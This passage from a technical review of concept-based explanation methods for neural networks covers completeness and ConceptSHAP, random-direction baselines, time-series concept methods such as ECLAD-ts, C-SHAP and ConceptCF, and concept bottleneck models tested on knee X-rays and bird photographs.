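To find concepts automatically, Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and the mapping *r* together, leaving the network unchanged. They maximise

log P(y | g(r(v(x)))) + R(c).

The first term is the log of the probability that the correct label *y* receives when the network works from the concept scores alone. It stands in for accuracy, which changes in jumps and is therefore hard to optimise. The second term encourages concepts that people can understand:

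R(c) = λ₁ · average(zₜ · cₖ) − λ₂ · average(cⱼ · cₖ).

The first average compares each concept vector *c*ₖ with the activations *z*ₜ of the *K* parts closest to it, where *K* is half the average number of examples per class. A high value means these parts all lie close to the concept, so they should resemble one another. The second average compares the concept vectors with each other, and the minus sign penalises sets in which they are alike.

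The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much completeness to give up for coherence. Yeh and colleagues recommend large weights that still leave completeness high, usually above 0.95. They used 0.1 for artificial images and film reviews, and 10 for animal photographs, where the network was deeper and harder to optimise. On the artificial images, any weights between 0.05 and 0.3 kept completeness above 0.93.

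The concepts apply to all classes, whereas ACE looks for concepts within one class. The analyst still has to choose how many to learn.

### Dividing the score with ConceptSHAP

Completeness describes the whole set, so Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to give each concept a share. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time in every possible order, and each player's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins. In ConceptSHAP, the players are concepts and the winnings are completeness, written η. With *m* concepts, the value of concept *i* is

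sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ],

where the sum covers every subset *S* of the other concepts. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
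- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if a new score is a weighted sum of two completeness scores, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.

Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.3, and both together 0.8. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if they come second, so their value is the average, 0.55. Grass adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the completeness of both concepts together. In an XOR of two features, each concept adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so both have a value of 0.5. ConceptSHAP therefore assigns positive values to concepts that matter only in combination, while TCAV can miss them.

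A concept's value also depends on the rest of the set. If the set contained only stripes and an exact copy of stripes, each would have a value of 0.3, even though the network would be the same. A low value may therefore mean that another concept in the set carries the same information.

The formula quickly becomes impractical, because *m* concepts have 2ᵐ subsets. The 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in animal photographs have about nine quadrillion subsets, and each requires finding the best *r*. Yeh and colleagues instead use KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression.

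To measure a concept's importance to one class, Yeh et al. calculate completeness only on examples of that class, using the *r* they have already trained. The average of the concept's importance values across classes, weighted by class size, equals its overall ConceptSHAP value, as additivity requires.

### Fifteen shapes, of which five matter

To test whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues generated images in which each of 15 shapes appeared with probability one half, in a random colour and position. They trained a network to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was the XOR of the second and third shapes.

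Each method then had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning each judged two randomly chosen methods, so eight people judged each method. For every concept, they looked at the ten image patches closest to it and chose the shape the patches had in common. The table shows how many of the five relevant shapes they identified on average, and how many of their answers matched the most common answer. The alignment score, which is calculated without people, measures how accurately the concept vectors detect the five shapes.

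| Method | Correct shapes | Agreed answers | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not calculated |

ACE often returned the same shape more than once. One PCA concept mixed two shapes, and one k-means concept showed a shape unrelated to the labels.

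The result shows that the method can recover known concepts, but the task suited it unusually well. The method's objective rewards concepts that predict the labels, which only the five relevant shapes do. PCA and k-means look for patterns in the activations without using the labels, so they are less likely to pick out those shapes. ACE uses the network's output, but it selects concepts by TCAV score, and five of the 15 labels involve XOR, which TCAV handles poorly.

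### Animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also applied the method to an Inception-V3 network that recognised 50 kinds of animal from the Animals with Attributes dataset with 90% accuracy. They learned 70 concepts and removed one from each pair that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 53, so the penalty on similar concepts had not prevented duplicates. Many of the remaining concepts were relevant to several classes. Grass mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

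The set had higher completeness than the sets found by ACE, PCA and k-means. It was also much more complete than concepts learned without the completeness term, so the coherence terms alone do not produce a complete set.

The published examples give a favourable picture of how understandable the concepts are. For each class, Yeh and colleagues show the concepts with the highest ConceptSHAP values, but only those whose closest patches have an average similarity above 0.8 to the concept vector. A concept that contributes a great deal to completeness could therefore be left out because its patches had little in common.

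For text, Yeh et al. used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The table lists some frequent words in the phrases closest to each concept. The last column gives the network's average score for a set of reviews after the researchers added five such phrases to the end of each review. Higher scores are more positive, and the average without the phrases was 0.516.

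| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Score with phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.901, although efficiency requires 0.97. Estimating them by regression may explain the difference.

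A network with two classes needs only one number to decide between them, and a single direction in the last hidden layer can supply it. This makes it less surprising that four concepts are nearly complete. Fewer concepts might have been almost as complete, and the separation into four kinds of phrase may come more from the coherence terms than from the network.

The added phrases changed the prediction scores as expected, and Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept scores are closely related to how the network makes its predictions. But words such as "worst" and "awful" would probably lower the score of any network trained on film reviews, whether or not it represented them along the concept vector. Adding equally negative phrases that are far from the concept vector would have been a stricter test.

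Concept 1 also had a much larger effect than concept 2 but a lower ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps recover correct answers, which can differ from how strongly it changes the output.

### Random directions as a baseline

A serious objection to completeness is that the mapping *r* may recover the prediction from concepts that mean nothing. In the toy zebra network, the logit is 3 × stripes + 2 × grass. Suppose someone replaces these two concepts with the arbitrary directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A photograph with 0.6 for stripes and 0.5 for grass then has the scores 0.76 and 0.18, which tell a person nothing. Yet a simple calculation recovers the original values:

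0.6 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.6 for stripes, and 0.8 × 0.76 − 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.5 for grass.

The network can then compute the correct logit of 2.8. If *r* learns this calculation, the two arbitrary directions are complete.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If a layer has 2,048 entries but its activations vary in only 50 dimensions, 50 random directions are enough to reconstruct every activation exactly, with probability 1. If the activations instead lie on a curved surface, the number of random directions needed to preserve the distances between them grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the layer's size. The proof of exact reconstruction doesn't cover the scores that Yeh and colleagues use, because setting low values to zero discards information, which makes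 recovery harder but not necessarily impossible.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random directions on four image datasets. They inserted a layer of concept scores into a trained network and trained a new final classifier on those scores. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a network without the inserted layer. Concepts from labelled images or language models gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions. Completeness is a somewhat stricter test because it keeps the network's original upper part, but it also allows trained parameters after the concept scores.

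Similarly, *VLG-CBM* (2024), a paper on networks with a concept layer, cites a finding that enough randomly selected concepts can approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree to make it harder for random concepts to reach high accuracy. With random concepts, the tree still classified 75% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, although it did worse than an ordinary concept layer. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge in their review that scores along a random direction still carry predictive information.

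Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, directly tested the mapping from the completeness score on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the object categories in the Caltech-101 dataset. They started with an explanation that should be perfect, with concept directions and importances taken from the weights of the network's last layer. They then replaced the importances with random values, and later the directions as well. The table shows how often the label recovered from each explanation matched the network's own. ICE's measure uses a reconstruction that needs no further training. SURF, which Kumar and Ahuja propose, multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results.

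| Explanation | Completeness mapping | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

With the completeness mapping, the meaningless explanation looked almost perfect and the perfect one looked useless. The second result is probably due to training not finding a suitable mapping. One should exist, since the network's own weights give the class scores directly. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the mapping to minimise the error in the logits instead, agreement was about 6% for both explanations. Completeness is defined by the best possible mapping, but an analyst can only report the best one that training finds. A score may therefore be low because of poor training or high because the mapping is flexible.

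Random importances made no difference to the completeness mapping or to ICE's measure, because neither uses them. Even for SURF, label agreement fell only slightly, but the error in the class probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, each with five concepts per class. The concepts and ConceptSHAP values from Yeh and colleagues' method had a probability error of 0.882, practically the same as the random explanation's 0.883. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195. The comparison puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, because its values divide up a network's accuracy and weren't meant as weights for calculating a class score. It still shows that a person can't work out the network's answer from the concept scores and ConceptSHAP values alone. They would also need the trained mapping *r*,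 which is itself a neural network that nobody has explained.

These results also weaken Yeh and colleagues' suggestion that when a set of concepts is highly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. Random directions can be highly complete without the network relying on them in particular.

Completeness is more informative when the set is small, because a few random directions usually lose much of the activation. An analyst can check this by scoring the same number of random directions and reporting both results. If 50 learned concepts score 0.95 and 50 random directions score 0.93, the 0.95 is very little evidence that the learned concepts are better than random directions.

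### What reconstruction error guarantees

Kůr and colleagues connect completeness to the reconstruction methods from the previous section, such as non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, in which a decoder turns concept values back into an approximate activation. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

All three errors are root mean squares over the inputs:

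- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output it gives when *g* receives the reconstructed activation.
- Completeness error is the smallest difference that any function could achieve when it predicts the network's output from the concept values.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of *g*, a limit on how much *g* can magnify the distance between two activations.

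The first inequality holds because completeness error is the lowest error over a set of functions that includes decoding the concept values and running *g*. The second follows from the definition of L.

In the toy zebra network, L is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Clustering replaced the activation (0.6, 0.5, 0) with the centre (0.8, 0, 0), which is about 0.54 away. The bound therefore allows an output error of up to 1.94, but the logit fell by only 0.4, from 2.8 to 2.4. The bound is loose here because the error in stripes raised the logit while the error in grass lowered it.

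Kůr and colleagues also found fidelity errors well below the bound in a ResNet-50, using five methods and between 5 and 50 concepts. Just before the last layer, the error was about a quarter of what the bound allowed. One step earlier, before the network averages its activations over the positions in the image, it was about a tenth. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions to which *g* responds weakly, and at the earlier point the averaging also cancelled part of the errors. Kůr and colleagues then trained new functions to predict the output from the concept values, but this reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original decoders were already close to the best they could find.

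They also studied how to divide a single output among concepts, whereas ConceptSHAP divides the accuracy over a whole dataset. If both the decoder and *g* are weighted sums plus a constant, three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution give the same result: adding the concept to an empty set, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its value by the gradient. The contributions then add up exactly to the output for the reconstructed activation, which differs from the real output by the fidelity error. For a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it was of little practical use.

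The main bound guarantees a small completeness error when the reconstruction error is small and L is not too large, but a large reconstruction error doesn't show that the concepts are incomplete. For example, a method that lost all information about daylight would reconstruct the toy network's activations badly and still predict every logit correctly. The errors are also averages over outputs, so a small error can still change the label when two classes have almost the same score. The completeness error therefore isn't interchangeable with Yeh and colleagues' measure of completeness, which counts correct labels.

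The bound also doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything or that the network uses them. If 50 random directions allow reconstruction with zero error, the bound correctly implies that they are complete.

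## Explaining time-series predictions with concepts (Küsters et al.)

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the vibration of a motor or the electrical activity of a heart. In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone can check an explanation that refers to a rooster's comb in an image, but a signal often means little to people who don't know the field. They sort explanation methods into those based on time points, subsequences and whole examples. Trends, frequencies and average levels fit none of these categories well, because they have no single location and showing a whole example doesn't isolate them.

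Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, give the example of a network that uses 100 pressure readings from an aircraft engine to predict how many more cycles the engine will run. When they scored each reading separately, the importance was spread across the series and revealed little, but the trend stood out when they scored properties of the whole signal. Changing one reading barely affects the slope of a line through all 100, so no single reading receives much of a trend's importance.

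### Changing a feature and watching the prediction

Conceptual Explanation, the method of Küsters et al., tests abstract features of the input. These features can be local or global, and experts can define them using their own knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, the method identified the causes in the data that led to correct predictions on three time-series datasets. The abstract doesn't name the datasets or give any figures.

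Küsters and colleagues apply handcrafted filters to the signals to create examples that lack certain frequencies, according to *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025). Suppose a network gives a motor a 0.9 probability of being faulty, and filtering out a hum at 120 hertz lowers this to 0.3. The prediction then depends on the hum, or on something else the filter removed with it.

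Küsters also worked on an earlier system, *TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019), which relates a network's decisions to statistical features of the signal. It uses these features to explain the decisions in plain language, with one level for experts and another for novices.

Conceptual Explanation is model-agnostic and needs only inputs and outputs, so it can test whether a prediction depends on a concept, but it cannot show where or how the network represents that concept. An analyst would not learn, for example, whether the network detects the hum in its first layer or assembles it in a much later one.

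Holzapfel and colleagues object that features taken from the data are not necessarily those the network has learned, especially if it relies on a shortcut. This is more of a problem for discovering concepts than for testing them. If the network ignores a feature, the test will show that changing it doesn't change the prediction. But the analyst won't find a shortcut based on a feature they didn't test.

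Treating the model as a black box also makes it easy to compare models that have little in common internally. *timeXplain* (2020), which explains single predictions through time intervals, frequencies and statistics of the series, revealed surprising similarities between classifiers that seem to work on different principles. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024) also treat the model as a black box, but their concepts are predefined segments of the series, so a trend would be hard to express.

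### Vibration concepts in a hidden layer

TCAV does use the network's internal activations, but it needs examples of each concept. These are harder to collect for time series than for visual concepts such as stripes, partly because a concept may appear halfway through a series. In an experiment with artificial data, *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) therefore set the time of interest at 25 steps after the concept had appeared.

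Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, simulated their examples. A ball bearing supports a rotating shaft between an inner and an outer ring. Whenever a ball hits a defect in one of the rings, the impact makes nearby machine parts ring briefly. The number of impacts per second depends on the location of the defect:

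outer ring: (n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) cos α)

inner ring: (n/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) cos α)

Here *n* is the number of balls, *f* the number of rotations per second, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the bearing, and α the contact angle. With nine balls, 30 rotations per second, *d*/*D* = 0.2 and α = 0, a defect in the outer ring causes 108 impacts per second, and one in the inner ring causes 162.

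Decker and colleagues simulated signals in which a decaying vibration follows each impact. The impacts came at the fault's characteristic rate in the concept examples and at a random rate in the comparison examples. All other settings, such as loudness and noise, varied in both sets, so the CAV should capture the impact rate and not a feature that accompanies it. Such control is rarely possible with photographs. However, the simulated signals are idealised, and a network trained on real recordings may respond to them in unusual ways.

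Decker and colleagues trained five types of network to distinguish healthy bearings from those with inner-ring or outer-ring faults, using recordings from Case Western Reserve University and Paderborn University. A linear classifier could clearly separate the concept examples from the comparison examples in only two types, ResNet and DenseNet, so they calculated TCAV scores only for those two. Yet all five types were highly accurate on the Case Western data, and ResNet and DenseNet tended to do worse than the others on the Paderborn data. A network can evidently detect these faults without representing the impact rate linearly.

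On Paderborn recordings of artificially damaged bearings, most scores were around 50% or well below it. The impact rate could be read from the layer, but the predictions were not very sensitive to it. On recordings of realistic damage, DenseNet scored about 80% for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. It also recognised 89% of the outer-ring faults but only 60% of the inner-ring faults. This suggests that the network never learned to use the impact rate for inner-ring faults, although two fault types in one network are not much evidence.

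The scores also may not measure the share of signals that were sensitive to the concept. Decker and colleagues took the activations from the layer just before the output and averaged the scores of ten CAVs. If only a weighted sum follows that layer, each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, as explained in the section on TCAV. An average of 80% would then mean that eight of the ten CAVs pointed in a favourable direction.

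### Clustering the activations at each moment

ECLAD-ts, the method of Holzapfel and colleagues, needs no examples of concepts. It is for convolutional networks, whose layers keep the time steps in order but often at a coarser resolution. ECLAD-ts stretches the activations of several layers to the length of the input and stacks them, so that each time step has one list of numbers. K-means then groups the time steps with similar lists, and each cluster is a concept. The analyst displays a concept by highlighting its time steps.

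To score a concept, Holzapfel and colleagues measure how far apart the network's class outputs are and take the gradient of this distance with respect to the input. They sum the gradient over the concept's time steps, separately for each channel (one sensor's signal), then average over the dataset and scale the results to between −1 and 1. They take a positive score to mean that the concept helps distinguish the classes, and a negative score to mean that it makes the network less certain. But the sum gives the effect of raising the signal slightly throughout those time steps, which could differ from the effect of removing the pattern.

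They tested the method on artificial signals with known patterns, using three types of network, each trained with ten random seeds. In one dataset, one class of signals contained a particular pattern and the other contained only background. A ResNet-18 classified every validation signal correctly, but its most important concept was uninterrupted background. Holzapfel and colleagues call this a shortcut. It is harmless in this dataset because a signal has uninterrupted background exactly when it lacks the pattern.

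In a dataset with two channels, only ECLAD-ts placed the patterns in the right channel. ConceptSHAP often failed to produce coherent importance values on the simpler tasks, where one concept is enough to classify every signal. Holzapfel and colleagues explain that removing any single concept can leave accuracy perfect if the others carry the same information. Exact Shapley values would divide the importance among such concepts, so the study's rough estimate from 20 rounds of sampling probably contributed to the failure.

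For real data, Küsters et al. used recordings of actors who drew and pointed either a prop gun or an empty hand. Earlier research had found that the two kinds of recording differ in an extra lifting movement before pointing and an overshoot when the hand comes down. The important concepts in a network with 96.6% accuracy matched these movements. On data from a metal press, the concepts helped explain an error in which the network mistook a slope in a signal of one class for the kind found in the other.

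Holzapfel and colleagues relied on visual inspection both to judge the results on real data and to choose the number of concepts to show. All their artificial patterns were local, and every ECLAD-ts concept is a set of highlighted time steps. So although the method uses the network's internals, it has the same difficulty with trends and overall levels that led Küsters and colleagues to reject heatmaps.

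*ECLAD-ts* measures importance with gradients, whereas *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests it by deleting concepts from a network that predicts patients' deaths. Removing the 26 highest-ranked of 64 concepts changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 randomly chosen concepts. Both figures include the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation, but the difference is evidence that the ranking reflects what the network uses.

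### Dividing a prediction among the parts of a signal

C-SHAP returns to testing from outside. Jutte and colleagues, who cite Küsters and colleagues for the finding that trend and frequency can explain a model better than single points, split each signal into six components:

signal = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency).

Trend is a straight line fitted to the signal, bias is the average level, and scale is the largest remaining swing. The low-frequency component contains slow changes, the high-frequency component contains rapid ones, and variance describes how the size of the rapid changes varies over time.

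C-SHAP then uses Shapley values to divide the model's prediction among the six components. To remove a component, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training signal, reassembles the signal and runs the model. It repeats this with 100 training signals and averages the outputs. Six components have only 64 subsets, so Jutte and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values exactly, with at most 6,400 runs of the model per explanation. Treating each of the 100 pressure readings as a separate component would give 2¹⁰⁰ subsets.

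For networks that recognised standing, walking, sitting and lying from a sensor above the knee, bias and scale were the most important concepts. This makes sense, because the average level reflects the angle of the leg and walking causes larger swings. But Jutte and colleagues had no independent knowledge of what the networks relied on, and they haven't yet tested whether users understand the explanations.

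The result depends on how one splits the signal. For one movement recording, scale ranked first with the six components above. With a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail, the coarse component ranked first and the rapid-oscillation component received little credit. Jutte and colleagues suggest that the wavelet transform spreads the size of the swings over several components. Other data may need different components. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds components for levels and peaks because the industrial signals contained sudden jumps. Wavelets could represent these jumps, but the resulting components were hard to interpret.

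### Finding a change that alters the prediction

Shapley values show how much each component contributed, but not what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, search for such a change, known as a counterfactual explanation. For a recording that a network classified as walking, the method found that the network would answer "sitting" if the scale were lower and the bias shifted. (The paper's abstract speaks of increasing the scale, apparently by mistake.)

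ConceptCF uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a group of candidates and keeps the best. The search starts from the most similar training signal that belongs to a different class. Scale, bias and trend are single numbers, so the algorithm changes them by adding random noise, within the range found in the training data. It replaces the other three components as a whole with similar ones from training signals, because noise at single points would put rapid changes into a component that is supposed to be slow. Candidates score better if:

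- the model is confident in the new class;
- the signal stays close to the original;
- few components differ from the original;
- the signal looks realistic.

Candidates receive a large penalty if the predicted class stays the same. Since the starting signal already has a different class and the best candidates always survive, the search cannot end without a valid answer.

Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets. ConceptCF changed between one and two of the six components on average, and they report that it made the fewest changes overall. This comparison is uneven because they counted components for ConceptCF but time points or subsequences for the other methods. For example, changing only the scale counts as one change, although it alters almost every point. On the movement data, ConceptCF's signals were closer to the originals than those of any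 other method, with an error of 0.19 compared with 0.54 to 0.99. On the other four datasets, an older method that adjusts single points produced signals closer to the originals than ConceptCF did.

### Changing one feature without changing others

All these tests assume that one can change a feature without altering the rest of the signal, which filters often can't do. A sudden jump contains many frequencies, so a filter that removes some of them also blurs the jump or surrounds it with ripples. If the prediction changes, the ripples may be the reason.

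C-SHAP and ConceptCF require a signal's components to add up to exactly that signal. This ensures that nothing is lost in the decomposition, but it doesn't keep the components independent once the analyst changes one. Suppose that at a signal's highest point, after division by the scale, the low-frequency component contributes 0.7 and the rapid changes 0.3. The analyst substitutes a low-frequency component that contributes only 0.4 there, and the new signal is no higher anywhere else. The largest swing, and therefore the scale, falls by 30%, although the analyst changed only the low-frequency component. C-SHAP would credit the resulting change in the prediction to low frequency.

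ConceptCF can instead use frequency bands from a Fourier transform. These avoid the problem because replacing one band leaves the others unchanged, but they are harder for most people to interpret. In the tests of ConceptCF, the choice between the two made little difference to the scores.

Even a clean change can produce a signal that no sensor would record, just as long steps along a CAV can produce unrealistic results. C-SHAP takes its substitutes from real signals, but it may combine the average level of a sitting person's signal with the swings of a walking person's. ConceptCF reduces this risk by preferring similar substitutes and by checking the result with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reproduce the training signals. If the autoencoder reproduces the altered signal much less accurately than the original, the candidate gets a lower score.

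By this measure, ConceptCF produced more realistic signals than most other methods but less realistic ones than Glacier, which changes signals inside the autoencoder's compressed representation. This gives Glacier an advantage on the test, and its changes are harder to describe in words. The test also measures only whether a signal resembles the training data, so a signal can score as realistic even if a change meant for one component has altered another.

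## Building concepts into the network (Koh et al., concept bottleneck models)

The methods in the previous sections explain an already trained network, so they depend on whatever concepts it learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead train a network to predict named concepts and then to predict the label from those concepts alone. An analyst can read the concept values directly and replace one to see how the predicted label changes.

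Researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether concept bottleneck models built with modern networks could match that accuracy, and whether people could correct the models' mistakes.

### The architecture, and one correction by hand

In the notation of the first section, *h* computes the activation of a chosen layer and *g* computes the output from it. To make a concept bottleneck, Koh and colleagues give the chosen layer exactly one unit per concept. During training they penalise the network whenever a unit's value differs from the true value of its concept. A prediction then runs

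x → ĉ = h(x) → ŷ = g(ĉ),

where ĉ is the list of predicted concept values. The upper part *g* can be a weighted sum, a small network or, in later work, a set of logical rules.

Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee with the formula

grade = 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.9 × joint narrowing,

where each concept runs from 0 to 3. For one X-ray it predicts 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the grade is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image and replaces the 2 with 0. The grade falls to 0.9. Such a replacement is an intervention.

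An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the prediction is not direct evidence about causes in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could make the predicted grade more accurate, even if reducing the swelling itself would not help the arthritis.

### Three training objectives

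Every training example needs an input *x*, a label *y* and the true concept values *c*. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits *h* to predict the true concepts from the inputs, and separately fits *g* to predict the labels from the true concepts. After training, *g* has to work with predicted concepts, which it has never seen.
- Sequential training fits *h* in the same way but then fits *g* to the concept values that *h* predicts, so *g* can adapt to its errors.
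- Joint training fits both parts at once.

The joint objective is to minimise, over all training examples,

L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(hⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y measures the error in the label, L_C measures the error in one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose training could lower the label error from 0.20 to 0.19 by letting the total concept error rise from 0.5 to 1.0. With λ = 1, the objective would go from 0.70 to 1.19, so training would avoid the change. With λ = 0.01, it would go from 0.205 to 0.200, and training would accept it. As λ approaches zero, the joint model turns into an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model.

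### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

The first dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with arthritis or a high risk of it. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and ten graded concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint and hardening of the bone. The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape.

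Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the X-rays and the share of wrong answers for the birds. The multitask network also learns from the concept labels, but its predictions don't have to pass through the concepts.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
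| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

On the X-rays, the joint bottleneck model had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for the standard network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. But this dataset may suit bottlenecks unusually well. Radiologists had assessed eight of the ten concepts only in patients who had definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero. The concept labels therefore contain some information about the grade that did not come from doctors looking for spurs.

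Koh and colleagues also call the results on birds competitive, which is generous given that the joint model made 14% more errors than the standard network and the independent model 37% more. The multitask network was the most accurate, so the concept labels were useful, and the loss in accuracy came from requiring every prediction to be based on the predicted concepts.

### Reading concepts from an ordinary network

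To compare bottlenecks with post-hoc methods, Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on the standard networks. On the X-rays, the best probe had a concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. These errors are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The average correlation with the true values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottlenecks.

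On the birds, the probes' error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the bottlenecks. An average attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would have an error of roughly 0.10. But the probes had learned more than that small difference suggests. Their F1 score, which ignores correctly predicted absences, was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottlenecks.

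A CAV is the direction of such a probe, so these errors should concern users of TCAV, although Koh and colleagues did not calculate any TCAV scores. The bottleneck's advantage is unsurprising, since its whole network was trained using concept labels, while the probes were linear readouts from a network trained without them. For the birds, they probed only one layer, and probes on another layer might have predicted the concepts better.

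The two methods also have different purposes. TCAV is meant to describe an existing network, and if that network barely represents bone spurs, a good description should reflect this. A bottleneck model with more accurate concepts explains its own predictions, which it may reach quite differently from the standard network. Koh and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the activation without changing the others.

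### Interventions

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by copying the recorded concept values into the models, so no doctor or birdwatcher took part. For the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two concepts lowered the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its upper part had been trained on true concept values. Without any corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its units did not match the concepts well. The same λ was chosen for the bird model. No single value is safe for every dataset, because the effect of λ depends on the sizes of the concept and task errors.

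Replacing the small network *g* with a weighted sum made X-ray interventions less effective, although both versions had been about equally accurate before any intervention. This result also remains unexplained.

On the bird data, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order. They had to correct several groups to reduce the error substantially. The joint and sequential models pass concept logits to *g*, and a logit has no natural value for "certainly present". Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present concept and to the 5th for an absent one. A joint model that passed probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was higher, at 0.224 compared with 0.199 for the joint model that passed logits.

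The bird results are optimistic for another reason. The original annotations came from crowdworkers and were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept values. A correction therefore supplies a fact about the species, which a person looking at one photograph might not know.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. Each species appeared against one kind of background in training, such as a forest path, but the pairings changed in the test, so a network that had learned to recognise the background would misidentify the birds. The standard network's error was 0.627, compared with 0.482 for both the joint and independent models.

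Many species share each concept, so the background is a poor clue to "black wings" when the training images show them against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

### How a concept value can leak

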